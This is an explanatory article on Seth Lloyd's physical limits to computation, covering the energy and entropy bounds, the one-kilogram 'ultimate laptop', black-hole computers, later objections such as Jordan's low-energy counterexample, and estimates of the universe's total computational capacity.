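# Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" and the computational capacity of the universe

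## The two physical rules behind Lloyd's figures

Seth Lloyd's figures rest on two physical rules: the energy of a system limits how fast it can compute, and its entropy limits how much it can store. Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied them to an "ultimate laptop" in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in *Nature* in 2000. This imaginary computer has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, and works at the physical limits of speed and memory. Lloyd put its top speed at about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Two years later he applied the same reasoning to the whole universe. Physicists have since disagreed about what such numbers measure, and writers on artificial intelligence have quoted them as evidence of how far a mind could in principle surpass the human brain.

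Lloyd asked how powerful a computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it. He did not extrapolate from Moore's law, the doubling of computing power roughly every two years, because he regarded it as a law of human ingenuity that would break down at some point. His reasoning applies whatever computers are made of in a thousand years, because any computer is a physical system with a certain energy and a certain number of possible states, and a few constants connect those two quantities with computing. The speed of light, c, determines the energy contained in a mass (E = mc²) and the time a signal needs to cross the machine. The reduced Planck constant, ħ, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, converts energy into a rate of change. (The ordinary Planck constant h is 2πħ.) The gravitational constant, G, determines how far one could compress the machine before it became a black hole. Boltzmann's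 constant, k, converts entropy into bits. The result is an upper limit on computing power, but Lloyd offered no design for a machine that would reach it and no assurance that anyone could ever build one.

A bit is the information that distinguishes two possible states, such as 0 and 1, and a system with N distinguishable states can hold log2 N bits. Entropy is a measure of how many microscopic states a system could be in. In quantum mechanics, two states are distinguishable, or orthogonal, if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Most pairs of quantum states overlap to some degree, so no measurement can tell them apart every time. An operation, or op, is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit, and in Lloyd's count each operation takes a system from one state to an orthogonal one. Most of the later dispute is about this definition of an operation.

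Lloyd had several forerunners. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that matter can process at most c²/h bits per second per kilogram, about 1.4 × 10^50, or a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Jacob Bekenstein objected to Bremermann's use of the uncertainty principle, as Deffner and Campbell recount in *Quantum speed limits* (2017), and reached a similar limit from the maximum entropy of a sphere with a given radius and energy. Rolf Landauer showed in the early 1960s that erasing one bit at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing anything.

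Landauer and Bennett together showed that heat does not set the ultimate limit on computation. John von Neumann had guessed that every logical step must release some heat. Landauer found that only steps that lose information must do so. The operation AND, for example, turns two bits into one, and nobody can tell from an output of 0 which inputs produced it. The microscopic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules. At room temperature, the minimum heat released is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit lost. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the figure for a modern transistor near 10^-16 joules per operation, tens of thousands of times more.

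Reversible computation avoids the loss by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. The Toffoli gate, a logic gate with three inputs and three outputs, flips its third bit only when the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it erases nothing. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and Toffoli gates with other inputs can perform the rest of ordinary logic. In principle, then, a computer can draw energy from a battery, use it to drive a gate and put it back afterwards. In practice some erasure remains, because a computer that corrects its own errors has to erase the record of them. But Lloyd's first rule concerns the energy a computer has while it runs, and does not require the computer to use that energy up.

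### Energy limits speed

A quantum state with a single exact energy never changes in any way that a measurement could reveal. Change requires a combination of states with different energies, whose wave-like phases drift apart over time. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm showed in 1945 that a system whose energy has a spread ΔE needs at least πħ/2ΔE seconds to reach an orthogonal state. That leaves a gap, because a system can have a modest average energy and an enormous spread. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), closed it. They proved that a system with average energy E above its ground state, the state of lowest energy, needs at least

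πħ/2E = h/4E

seconds to reach an orthogonal state, however large the spread.

The proof takes only a few lines, and Ng (2008) reproduces it in an appendix to *Spacetime foam*. Measure all energies from the ground state, and let p_n be the probability of finding the system at energy E_n, so that the average energy is E = Σ p_n E_n. After a time t, the overlap between the system's state and its starting state is

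S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ).

The real part of this sum is Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ), and the imaginary part is −Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ). Now for every x that is zero or positive,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Put x = E_n t/ħ, multiply by p_n and add up over all the energies. The term in x becomes the average energy, and the result is

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When the system reaches an orthogonal state, the real and imaginary parts of S are both zero. The inequality then reduces to 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t ≥ πħ/2E.

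A single quantum bit, or qubit, can reach this limit exactly. Take a qubit with two energy levels, 0 and 2E. Its logical state 0 is an equal superposition of the two levels with their phases aligned, and its logical state 1 is the same superposition with the phases opposed. Both states have an average energy of E. If the qubit is left alone, the phase of the upper level turns relative to the lower one at a rate of 2E/ħ. After πħ/2E seconds it has made half a turn, and 0 has become 1. After another πħ/2E seconds the qubit is back at 0. With one electronvolt of energy, roughly that of a chemical bond, a flip takes at least a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). According to Lloyd, gates in the small quantum computers of 2000 already worked at this limit, if one counts only the energy of the interaction that flips the qubit and not the energy in the mass of the atoms.

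The limit for a whole computer is the sum of the limits for its gates. A gate with energy E₁ performs at most 2E₁/πħ operations per second, a gate with energy E₂ at most 2E₂/πħ, and so on, so a computer with total energy E performs at most 2E/πħ. Dividing the energy equally among N gates gives each gate E/N. Each then runs at 1/N of the speed that a single gate with all the energy would reach, so the total stays the same. A designer can choose a few fast gates or many slow ones, but no architecture raises the limit.

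The rate 2E/πħ applies to a system that alternates between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long series of mutually orthogonal states can reach only half that rate. They therefore calculated that an extra joule adds about 3 × 10^33 operations per second, whereas Lloyd's formula gives 6 × 10^33. Lloyd acknowledges the slower rate for operations that cycle through many states and uses the faster one for simple logic, but a factor of two makes little difference to numbers around 10^50.

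Physicists have also tested speed limits of this kind in the laboratory. In *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021) held atoms in a trap made of laser light and used a 45-nanosecond pulse to put each atom into two internal states at once. The trap was slightly displaced for one state, so the copy of the atom in that state began to move while the other stayed still as a reference. A second pulse made the copies interfere. The team used the strength of the interference to determine how far the moving copy had departed from its starting state, and the early part of the motion to determine its average energy and energy spread. They tried 34 combinations of displacement and starting state, and no data point violated either limit.

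In most runs only the Mandelstam–Tamm limit mattered. In a few runs, where the displacement was small, the limit set by average energy took over at later times. The atoms in those few runs never came near an orthogonal state, so the experiment supports a more general form of the theorem, which covers partial changes. It did not time a complete flip. *Quantum highway* (2024) extended such measurements to a three-level system and to a group of qubits. The theorem is not in serious doubt, but how far it limits computing depends on whether a logical step has to end in an orthogonal state.

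### Entropy limits memory

The second rule is mostly a translation between two ways of counting. If a system has W possible microscopic states, its entropy is S = k ln W, and the number of bits it can hold is log2 W. Putting the two together gives

bits = S/(k ln 2).

A row of 1,000 atoms, each with two states, has 2^1000 possible states and so holds 1,000 bits. Nobody can list the states of a lump of hot matter one by one, but physicists can calculate its entropy from its energy and volume, then convert that entropy into a number of bits.

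The entropy in the formula is the maximum the system could have at its energy and volume. High entropy usually means disorder, which would make a memory useless, but Lloyd uses the maximum entropy only to count the states the computer can move among. He assumes that the computer is in one completely determined state at every moment, so its actual entropy is zero. Reilly and Lloyd make the distinction explicit by defining usable memory as the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, which is zero for a system in thermal equilibrium.

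Dividing the first rule by the second gives the maximum speed of each bit when the whole memory is in use, 2k ln 2 · E/πħS operations per second. Energy divided by entropy is roughly a temperature, so this is about kT/ħ, or 4 × 10^13 operations per second at room temperature. A hotter memory can flip each of its bits more often, which is why computers at Lloyd's limits are extremely hot.

### Can a computer outrun the energy limit?

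The theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. Lloyd's rule treats this as a limit on how many logical steps a computer can take, and the main objection is that this follows only if every step ends in an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed a system for which the limit on steps does not follow.

Jordan starts from a design by the physicist Richard Feynman. For a computation of G gates, the design adds a second set of qubits to those that hold the data. The second set acts as a clock, with positions numbered along a line, and a fixed interaction links each position to the next. When the clock moves forward one position, the corresponding gate acts on the data, and when it moves back, it undoes that gate. The clock behaves like a particle sliding along a line, and its position shows how much of the computation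 is complete.

Jordan gives the particle the form of a wavepacket, a travelling wave spread over about as many positions as there are gates. If the particle instead sat at one sharp position at a time, each step would take the machine to an orthogonal state, and Lloyd's count would apply. A wave this wide would normally start with part of the computation already done, so Jordan adds idle steps at both ends of the line, during which the clock advances but the data don't change. The packet begins entirely among the first idle steps and finishes almost entirely among the last. When it advances by one position, it still covers nearly all the same positions, so the machine's state hardly changes. The packet reaches an orthogonal state only after moving by its own full width, by which time it has passed a number of gates comparable to G. The complete run goes through about three orthogonal states,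 whether the computation has a thousand gates or a billion.

The broad packet also has very little energy, since the energy of a quantum wave depends on how sharply it varies along the line. In Jordan's system the average energy above the ground state falls as 1/G². The run takes a time proportional to G², so the clock speed, gates divided by time, falls as 1/G. The machine therefore gets slower as the computation gets longer, but its energy falls faster than its speed, and the ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to G. Lloyd's rule would require that ratio to stay below a fixed number. In one worked example, with 2G idle steps at each end, a measurement at the finish finds the whole computation complete with a probability of at least 88%. (Jordan prints the Margolus–Levitin time as h/2E, twice the correct value for a single step, but a factor of two is irrelevant to a ratio that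 grows without bound.)

In Jordan's account, the gates act in order even though the time at which any one of them acts is very uncertain. The uncertainties are all correlated, so wherever the clock is found, every earlier gate has acted and no later one has.

None of this contradicts Margolus and Levitin's theorem, which still limits the number of orthogonal states per second. If "operation" means a change to an orthogonal state, Lloyd's total is still correct. But the assumption that useful computing requires one such change per gate is wrong. Dugić and Ćirković had made a related point in *Quantum information processing* (2002), noting that many quantum algorithms rely on steps that do not end in orthogonal states. In *Complexity Is Simple!* (2017), Cottrell and Montero traced the assumption to Lloyd's focus on gates that do classical logic on definite strings of 0s and 1s. Two different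 strings are always orthogonal, so the assumption holds for a machine that works that way. For gates that barely alter the state, Cottrell and Montero know of no useful limit based on average energy.

Jordan does not conclude that computing speed is unlimited, and the construction has drawbacks. The simplest version needs about one clock qubit for every gate. A more compact clock is possible, but each interaction must then involve more qubits, and Jordan did not find a way to combine a compact clock with interactions only between neighbours. Jordan also did not know whether such a low-energy computation could survive noise and imperfect construction. This seems the most serious practical doubt, since the scheme depends on a delicate wave staying intact for the entire run.

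A cap on interaction strength might also restore a speed limit, because holding the energy steady while the clock speed grows would require strengthening the individual interactions in proportion to G². A cap on how densely qubits can be packed, combined with a maximum signal speed, might do the same, because two qubits cannot interact faster than a signal can travel between them. If qubits were as far apart as atoms in a solid, about 10^-10 metres, light would take about 3 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between them. Such limits could still allow extremely high speeds, but they would have a different basis from Lloyd's formula, and there is no reason to expect the same number.

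In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) thought that Jordan's comparison "could be unfair", because a system that imitates a circuit is not a complete algorithm and might not allow error correction with little energy. But Sinitsyn then offered another counterexample, in which a single qubit turns by 1/n of a full flip for each 1 in a long string of 0s and 1s. A final measurement rules out either 0 or n as the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. Each turn needs only 1/n of the control energy of a full flip in the same time. The task is narrow, and errors in the angle build up along the string, but it is a real computation on digital data. Deffner and Campbell accepted Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine computing speed.

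Recent work has not settled on one interpretation. Reilly and Lloyd restate the rule in its general form, with 2Et/πħ as the most operations a system can perform in a time t, without discussing Jordan's counterexample. Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, cites Jordan for the point that average energy by itself does not limit computing speed. Nasr's own theorem helps explain why small steps can take so little energy. It shows that the minimum product of energy and time needed to shift the average value of a measurable quantity shrinks with the square of the shift. A change a tenth as large can need as little as a hundredth of the energy in the same time.

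Nasr also notes that the Margolus–Levitin theorem assumes that the forces on the system do not vary with time, a restriction that applies even to full flips. Most gates in real quantum computers break this condition because outside pulses switch them on and off. Ishida and Hasegawa (2025) have to work around the same restriction in *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, which uses speed limits to infer the energy inside a quantum computer. The restriction is less of a problem for Lloyd's imaginary machine. If the computer includes whatever drives its gates, it is an isolated system and the theorem covers it as a whole, though not automatically each gate within it.

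## The one-kilogram computer, from one litre to a black hole

One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc² = 8.9874 × 10^16 joules, roughly the yield of a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. If all of this energy goes into flipping bits, the rate is 2E/πħ = 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. This rate doesn't depend on the volume or the material, and Lloyd needed the one-litre volume only to calculate the memory capacity. The rate counts changes from one state to an orthogonal one, so Jordan's counterexample to the general rule applies here too.

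No designer could put all this energy into a single bit. The bit would flip in about 2 × 10^-51 seconds, far less than the Planck time of 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the unit of time formed from ħ, G and c. Many physicists think nothing can happen faster than the Planck time. "Something is screwy," Lloyd said in *The Last Computer*, a news article from 2000. If the energy is divided among a billion bits, each bit flips in about 2 × 10^-42 seconds, well above the Planck time.

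### Temperature and memory

An exact figure for the memory would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, which nobody has. Lloyd made an estimate with a method that cosmologists use for the early universe. It treats the litre as a box of hot particles and finds the temperature at which they hold the available energy. In the simplest version the box contains only light. Photons at temperature T in a volume V have an energy of

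E = π²V(kT)⁴/15ħ³c³.

With E = mc² and V equal to one litre, the temperature is 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of the radiation is 4E/3T, which is 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing this by k ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

At its limits, the ultimate laptop is a litre of radiation at more than half a billion degrees. The radiation would exert a pressure of about 3 × 10^19 pascals on the walls, roughly a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. Lloyd conceded in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, a talk for a general audience, that the machine would have "relatively severe packaging problems".

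Counting only photons gives a lower bound, since neutrinos and gravitons would add some entropy. Electrons and positrons would add more if the box were somewhat hotter, because collisions would then create them in large numbers. These particles would increase the memory only slightly, because it grows as the fourth root of the number of particle types. Even if electrons and positrons counted in full, the memory would rise by less than a third.

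A more questionable assumption is that the whole kilogram can turn into radiation. Ordinary matter consists mostly of protons and neutrons, and in every process that physicists have observed, the number of these particles minus the number of their antiparticles stays the same. A hydrogen bomb converts less than 1 per cent of its fuel into energy. Lloyd set this conservation law aside, arguing that tiny black holes could form and evaporate inside the computer, which would violate the law. That may be right, but it means the headline figures already depend on untested physics.

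Dividing the speed by the memory gives about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per bit per second, which Lloyd rounds to 10^19. Light takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross a box ten centimetres wide. (The "10^9 seconds" in a caption in Lloyd's paper is a misprint.) Each bit therefore flips about ten billion times while a signal crosses the box. Lloyd and Ng (2004) point out in *Black Hole Computers* that a signal travels only about as far as the next particle during a single flip.

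So the machine has to work in parallel, as a huge array of small processors that exchange results comparatively slowly. This limits which calculations can make full use of the 10^50 operations. If every step had to wait for a result from the far side of the box, a calculation would advance by only about three billion steps per second, close to the clock rate of an ordinary processor.

### Heat and errors

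Even a reversible computer has to get rid of its errors, and by Landauer's principle expelling each erroneous bit takes at least 5.6 × 10^-15 joules at the laptop's temperature. Lloyd assumed that the errors leave as thermal radiation from the surface. A one-litre cube has six faces of 0.01 square metres each. At 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin they radiate a total of 4.04 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun.

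That power carries away about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The machine performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations in the same second, so it must make fewer than about one error in 10^10 operations, or it will overheat. (Lloyd's printed rate of 7.195 × 10^42 bits per square metre per second already includes all six faces, so one should multiply it by the area of a single face.)

The same power has to flow in as free energy, meaning energy that can do work. At that rate the laptop would replace all its energy in about 2 × 10^-10 seconds. Lloyd concluded that a machine correcting many errors would have to run below the maximum speed that the laws of physics allow.

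The same restriction applies to input and output. In the talk, Lloyd estimated the maximum data rate by imagining the litre's entire contents moving out at the speed of light, which gives between 10^40 and 10^42 bits per second. At the lower end of that range, only one bit can enter or leave for about every 50 billion operations, and error correction could use all of that communication capacity. The laptop would be best at problems with a short statement and a short answer that take an enormous amount of computation to solve.

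It is unclear whether anyone could control such a machine. Lloyd acknowledged that designers of quantum computers choose low energies and temperatures because they need control. The closest existing example in the paper is a collision between heavy nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven. Lloyd estimated that such a collision lasts about 10^-25 seconds, long enough for some 10^4 operations on at least 10^4 bits, or at most about one flip per bit. Physicists could in a sense program it by choosing the initial motions and internal states of the nuclei, but they would learn only how nuclei collide from the output.

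Lloyd's more general argument for optimism was that almost any quantum system whose interactions an experimenter can control could, in principle, carry out any digital computation. This is a good reason to think that hot matter obeys laws rich enough for computing, but a much weaker reason to think that anyone could set 10^31 hot particles to work on a chosen problem, because control over the interactions is a premise of the argument.

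### A computer of ordinary matter

Lloyd also considered a case in which the matter stays intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and each could hold one bit, for example in the direction of its spin. Small quantum computers already stored bits on single nuclei in 2000. If the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carry out the logic operations, each bit can flip about 10^15 times per second, the rate that the speed limit allows for an energy of roughly one electronvolt. The total is about 10^40 operations per second.

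Another calculation in the same paper suggests that 10^15 is a cautious figure. Two charged particles that perform a logical operation through their electrical attraction or repulsion take about 215 times as long as light takes to travel between them, whatever the distance. For particles 10^-10 metres apart, a typical spacing in a solid, that is about 7 × 10^-17 seconds, which would allow about 10^16 operations per second.

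This computer is about 50 billion times slower than the ultimate laptop, because nearly all its energy remains in the mass of its particles. Its memory is only about two million times smaller. Lloyd therefore expected engineers to get closer to the limit on memory than to the limit on speed.

Moving data would still be a problem. At 10^12 bits per second, reading this machine's roughly 10^25 bits once would take more than 300,000 years. Lloyd gave no error rate for it, but one can be calculated with the method used for the laptop. If a one-litre cube could lose heat only by radiating at 1,000 kelvin, it would emit about 3,400 watts and could expel some 4 × 10^23 bits per second. At 10^40 operations per second, it would have to make fewer than one error in about 3 × 10^16 operations. That requirement is stricter than the hot laptop's, though a liquid coolant would relax it. Even so, 10^40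 is the better figure for what a kilogram of matter might do, because it does not require turning protons into light or controlling a fireball.

### Compressing the kilogram

A smaller computer is better for a calculation whose steps depend on one another, because signals have less distance to cover. Shrinking the laptop at constant energy also makes its bits flip faster, because fewer bits share the energy. In Lloyd's formulas for radiation, the time a signal takes to cross the computer is proportional to its radius R, and the time a bit takes to flip is proportional to R^(3/4). The number of flips per bit during one crossing is therefore proportional to R^(1/4), so it falls slowly as the computer shrinks. If the laptop were ten thousand times narrower, each bit would still flip a billion times during a crossing.

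Compression ends when the kilogram becomes a black hole at the Schwarzschild radius, 2Gm/c² = 1.485 × 10^-27 metres. This is about a trillionth of the radius of a proton, and no known technology could compress a kilogram to anywhere near that size. The energy is still mc², so the maximum speed is still 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

The memory, however, is far smaller. Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that the entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area of its surface. For a hole of mass m, this gives

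bits = 4πGm²/(ħc ln 2),

or 3.827 × 10^16 bits for one kilogram, about five petabytes. In one way this figure is firmer than the one for the litre, because it does not depend on which kinds of particle exist.

Each bit now has more than two joules of energy and flips, on average, in 7 × 10^-35 seconds. A signal takes about 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to travel around the edge of the hole to the opposite side, so every bit can influence every other within the time of a single flip. Both times are as measured by a distant observer. Lloyd calls this computation fully serial, in the sense that the hole works as one unit and no part has to wait for a signal from another.

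The hole would quickly evaporate. Hawking found that black holes lose mass through a thermal glow, now called Hawking radiation, which is stronger for smaller holes. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, enough for about 10^32 operations. The standard formula in Reilly and Lloyd's paper, 5120πG²M³/ħc⁴, gives 8 × 10^-17 seconds, enough for about 5 × 10^34 operations. Lloyd and Ng put the lifetime at 10^-21 seconds.

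The gap between the first two figures comes from the number of particle types the hole can emit, since more types mean faster evaporation. Lloyd allowed for between ten and a hundred types, whereas the standard formula is based on far less emission. A one-kilogram hole has a temperature of about 10^23 kelvin, which corresponds to energies about a million times higher than those in the largest particle accelerator. Nobody knows how many types of particle exist at such energies. Lloyd thought there were probably many more than a hundred, so he treated 10^32 operations as an upper bound.

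### Could a black hole compute?

A programmer would encode the data and instructions in the matter that forms the black hole, or in matter that falls in later. Getting the output is harder, because it would have to come from the Hawking radiation, and that works only if the radiation carries information about what went in.

Hawking originally argued that a black hole destroys the information that falls into it. In the talk, Lloyd described a bet on the question between Hawking and the physicist John Preskill, and said he did not know who was right. By 2004 Hawking had changed his mind, and Lloyd and Ng reported that most physicists now expected the information to survive in a scrambled form. They described a possible mechanism proposed by Gary Horowitz and Juan Maldacena. Pairs of particles with linked quantum states appear at the edge of the hole, and one of each pair falls in while the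 other escapes. If everything that reaches the centre must end in one particular state, then destroying the infalling particle transfers the information to its partner outside. This mechanism goes beyond standard quantum mechanics, and in Lloyd's analysis it still seemed to lose a little information.

Even if all the information survives, reading it would be very hard. As Reilly and Lloyd explain, the early radiation looks completely random on its own. An observer could begin to recover the result only from about halfway through the evaporation, by measuring all the radiation emitted up to that point together, and would also need full knowledge of how the hole works inside. Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Scott Aaronson have suggested that a black hole scrambles information much as a good cipher does, so decoding it could take an enormous computation. In that case, decoding the result would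 be harder than solving the original problem, even though the hole computed it quickly.

Errors may be an even greater obstacle. Over its life, a hole of mass M performs a number of operations proportional to (M/m_P)⁴, where m_P is the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^-8 kilograms. Its memory is proportional only to (M/m_P)². Errors produce entropy, and the hole can hold no more entropy than its memory allows, so the fraction of operations that go wrong must stay below about (m_P/M)², which is 5 × 10^-16 for one kilogram. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that error correction "appears to be physically intractable" even for very small holes.

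This proportion is rough, and the numerical factors matter. Dividing the memory by the number of operations gives about 4 × 10^-16 with Lloyd's lifetime, but 8 × 10^-19 with the longer one. The limit also becomes stricter as the hole grows, so a larger hole would not help. The source of the errors is less clear. If a black hole obeys quantum mechanics exactly and nothing disturbs it, it makes no random errors, and the limit applies to flaws in its preparation and to disturbances from outside. But an error rate of one in 10^15 allows very little of either, and nobody has suggested how to build error correction into a black hole.

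The general limit on errors in Lloyd's 2000 paper does not account for this problem, because it assumes that a computer can expel errors as fast as if all its bits flew outwards at the speed of light. The highest tolerable error rate is then about twice the flip time divided by the crossing time. For the litre of radiation this gives roughly 2 × 10^-10, close to the result from surface heat, because radiation leaves at the speed of light. For a black hole the formula gives a number greater than 1, which sets no limit. The assumption fails there because the bits leak out over the black hole's whole lifetime, which even on the shortest estimate is about 10^14 times longer than light would take to cross a region of that size.

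Theorists have nevertheless applied Lloyd's speed limit to black holes, where "Lloyd's bound" now means a limit on how fast the complexity of a quantum state can grow. Complexity here is the smallest number of elementary gates needed to produce the state from a simple starting point. Brown, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity Equals Action*, conjectured that it equals the action, a standard quantity in physics, of a region reaching inside the hole, divided by πħ. For electrically neutral holes in a negatively curved model universe, the growth rate then settles at exactly 2Mc²/πħ, whatever their size. They had chosen the numerical factor to match Lloyd's limit for one hole, so the finding was that the same factor worked for the others. Large, highly charged holes seemed to break the bound, which they attributed to charged particles left out of the calculation. Cottrell and Montero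 offered a simpler explanation, that Lloyd's derivation does not apply if the gates act one after another, because each gate in a large hole then barely changes the state. Carmi, Chapman and colleagues (2017), in *On the Time Dependence of Holographic Complexity*, found that even neutral holes exceed the limit for a while before settling to it. *General Bounds on Holographic Complexity* (2021) treats the bound as false when action measures complexity, but partly proves a related bound for a measure based on volume. Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Stringy Effects on Holographic Complexity* (2026) reports a new violation, *Quantization-scheme-Independent Energy and Its Implications for Holographic Bounds* (2026) removes an apparent one by redefining the energy, and *A Timelike Quantum Focusing Conjecture* (2026) still uses the bound as a fundamental limit. None of these violations contradicts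 the Margolus–Levitin theorem, but they weaken the case for calling black holes the fastest computers in nature.

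## How much the universe can have computed

In *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, Lloyd (2002) applied the rules for speed and memory he had used for the ultimate laptop to everything within the cosmic horizon, the greatest distance from which a signal could have reached us since the Big Bang. He found that this region could have performed about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, or on 10^120 bits if gravity can store information too. If the universe is infinite, these totals cover only the part within the horizon.

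### Counting the operations

The calculation needs only the density of matter, ρ, and the age of the universe, t. Lloyd took the volume within the horizon to be about (ct)³, so the matter in it has an energy of about ρc⁵t³. Dividing by ħ gives the maximum number of operations per second. The energy of matter in a region that expands along with the universe stays roughly constant, so multiplying by the age gives the total:

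operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

For a universe with a density of 10^-27 kilograms (a little less than the mass of one hydrogen atom) per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, the estimate is about 2 × 10^119 operations. Lloyd rounded it to 10^120 and ignored factors such as 2π throughout.

A simpler formula follows from the fact that the universe is close to its critical density, at which galaxies have just enough energy of motion to escape one another's gravity. A galaxy at distance R recedes at a speed HR, where H, the Hubble constant, is roughly 1/t. Setting its kinetic energy equal to its gravitational energy gives a density of 3H²/8πG, or roughly 1/Gt². The total then becomes

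operations ≈ t²c⁵/Għ = (t/t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time. The total grows with the square of the age because an older universe has had more time to compute and also has more matter within its horizon.

The early universe adds little to the total. In the longer preprint of *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd worked back to the period when radiation held most of the energy. Expansion weakens radiation by stretching it, so the energy in a given region was greater at earlier times, in proportion to 1/√t. The possible rate of computing therefore becomes infinite as t approaches zero, but the total number of operations stays finite, at no more than twice what a constant energy would have given. Lloyd estimated that inflation, the burst of exponential expansion that many cosmologists place at the beginning, contributed at most 10^20 operations, give or take twelve orders of magnitude.

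Later texts often give 10^122 operations and 10^92 bits, and Lloyd mentioned 10^122 in his October 2002 talk *The Computational Universe*. The difference comes mainly from the choice of formula. At an age of 13.8 billion years, (t/t_P)² is 6.5 × 10^121, whereas the formula with Lloyd's density of 10^-27 gives only 8 × 10^119, because 1/Gt² is about 80 times that density. Dropping 3/8π accounts for a factor of about eight, and the rest arises because the true critical density is about nine times Lloyd's figure. The age matters much less, since using 13.8 instead of 10 billion years only doubles (t/t_P)².

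A more careful count also supports the higher figure. Space has expanded while light was crossing it, so the horizon is farther away than ct. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives the volume of the observable universe as 3.5 × 10^80 cubic metres, about 160 times (ct)³. Combining that volume with Lloyd's original density and the full rate of 2E/πħ gives a total of about 8 × 10^121. Lloyd's published paper mentions 10^123 as the result of keeping every factor. The usual figure of 10^120 is therefore probably too low by two or three orders of magnitude.

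### Counting the bits

For the memory, Lloyd imagined turning all the matter into radiation, as in the one-litre laptop. The result would be much colder, because matter is so thinly spread. At 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, the radiation would have a temperature of about 19 kelvin. Its entropy per unit volume is 4ρc²/3T, and T is proportional to the fourth root of the density, so the entropy in a volume (ct)³ is about k(ρc/ħ)^(3/4)(ct)³. (Lloyd's preprint and article both print the volume to the power 1/4 at this step, but the final result needs the full volume.) This simplifies to

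bits ≈ (ρc⁵t⁴/ħ)^(3/4) = (operations)^(3/4),

or 10^90. Starting from 10^122 operations gives about 3 × 10^91 bits, and using the larger volume directly gives about 2 × 10^92, so 10^92 is the natural partner of 10^122. On Lloyd's original figures, each bit could have flipped 10^30 times, or about two trillion times per second.

Gravity might allow far more memory. The holographic bound limits the information in a region to roughly one bit per square Planck length of its boundary's area. The Planck length is the distance light travels in one Planck time. A boundary with an area of about (ct)² therefore allows about (t/t_P)² bits, the same as the number of operations, so each bit would have flipped about once in the history of the universe. Lloyd warned that a proper count of gravity's bits has to wait for a quantum theory of gravity.

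Estimates of the universe's actual entropy depend heavily on whether they include gravity. Profumo and colleagues put the entropy of the microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, at 5.2 × 10^89 k, or about 7.5 × 10^89 bits. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, put the total for the observable universe at 3.1 × 10^104 k, nearly all of it in the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies. Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia (2026), in *How greedy is the Universe?*, adopt that total, although their own model of how black holes grew gives an entropy density about two-thirds as high. Profumo and colleagues give two lower values, 9 × 10^101 k in their main calculation and about 2 × 10^103 k in their summary table.

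Even the lowest of these is about a trillion times Lloyd's 10^90, so 10^90 cannot be the maximum for the universe as it is. Turning matter into radiation maximises entropy only if gravity plays no part. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so gathering matter into large black holes produces far more entropy. Lloyd's 10^90 is best read as the capacity of matter and radiation outside black holes. The black holes' entropy also cannot serve as memory, since usable memory excludes the entropy a system already has.

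### A ceiling, a floor or a count?

Lloyd offered three interpretations of the totals: an upper bound on what any computer can have done so far, a lower bound on the computation needed to simulate the universe, or a count of what the universe itself has computed. He considered only the last controversial.

The ceiling applies to a computer made of all the matter within the horizon and running since the Big Bang. For comparison, Lloyd generously estimated that all human-made computers had performed about 10^31 operations in the two years before his paper. He wrote that 10^120 operations could factor a million-bit number with the number field sieve, an algorithm for ordinary computers. This looks too optimistic, since the standard running-time estimate gives a limit of around 40,000 bits. The ceiling limits only changes to orthogonal states, so Jordan's counterexample weakens it too.

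Lloyd concluded that a direct simulation of the universe needs at least 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. He based this lower bound on a result that quantum computers can simulate any system whose parts interact locally, using as many bits as the system has and a number of operations proportional to the time simulated. But the result shows that this much computing is enough, not that it is necessary. Nearly all the energy in Lloyd's total is in the mass of protons and neutrons. An isolated proton at rest is in its lowest energy state and doesn't change internally, yet the formula assigns it about 9 × 10^23 operations per second. A simulator could skip these operations, so there is reason to doubt that the minimum is as high as Lloyd's figure.

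The same problem is more serious if the totals count operations that have actually happened. The Margolus–Levitin rate is a maximum, and a system may change much more slowly or not at all. To turn the maximum into a count, Lloyd has to define an operation as any turn of a system's quantum state by an average angle of π/2, the angle between orthogonal states. By this definition, a one-kilogram rock performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, the same number as the ultimate laptop.

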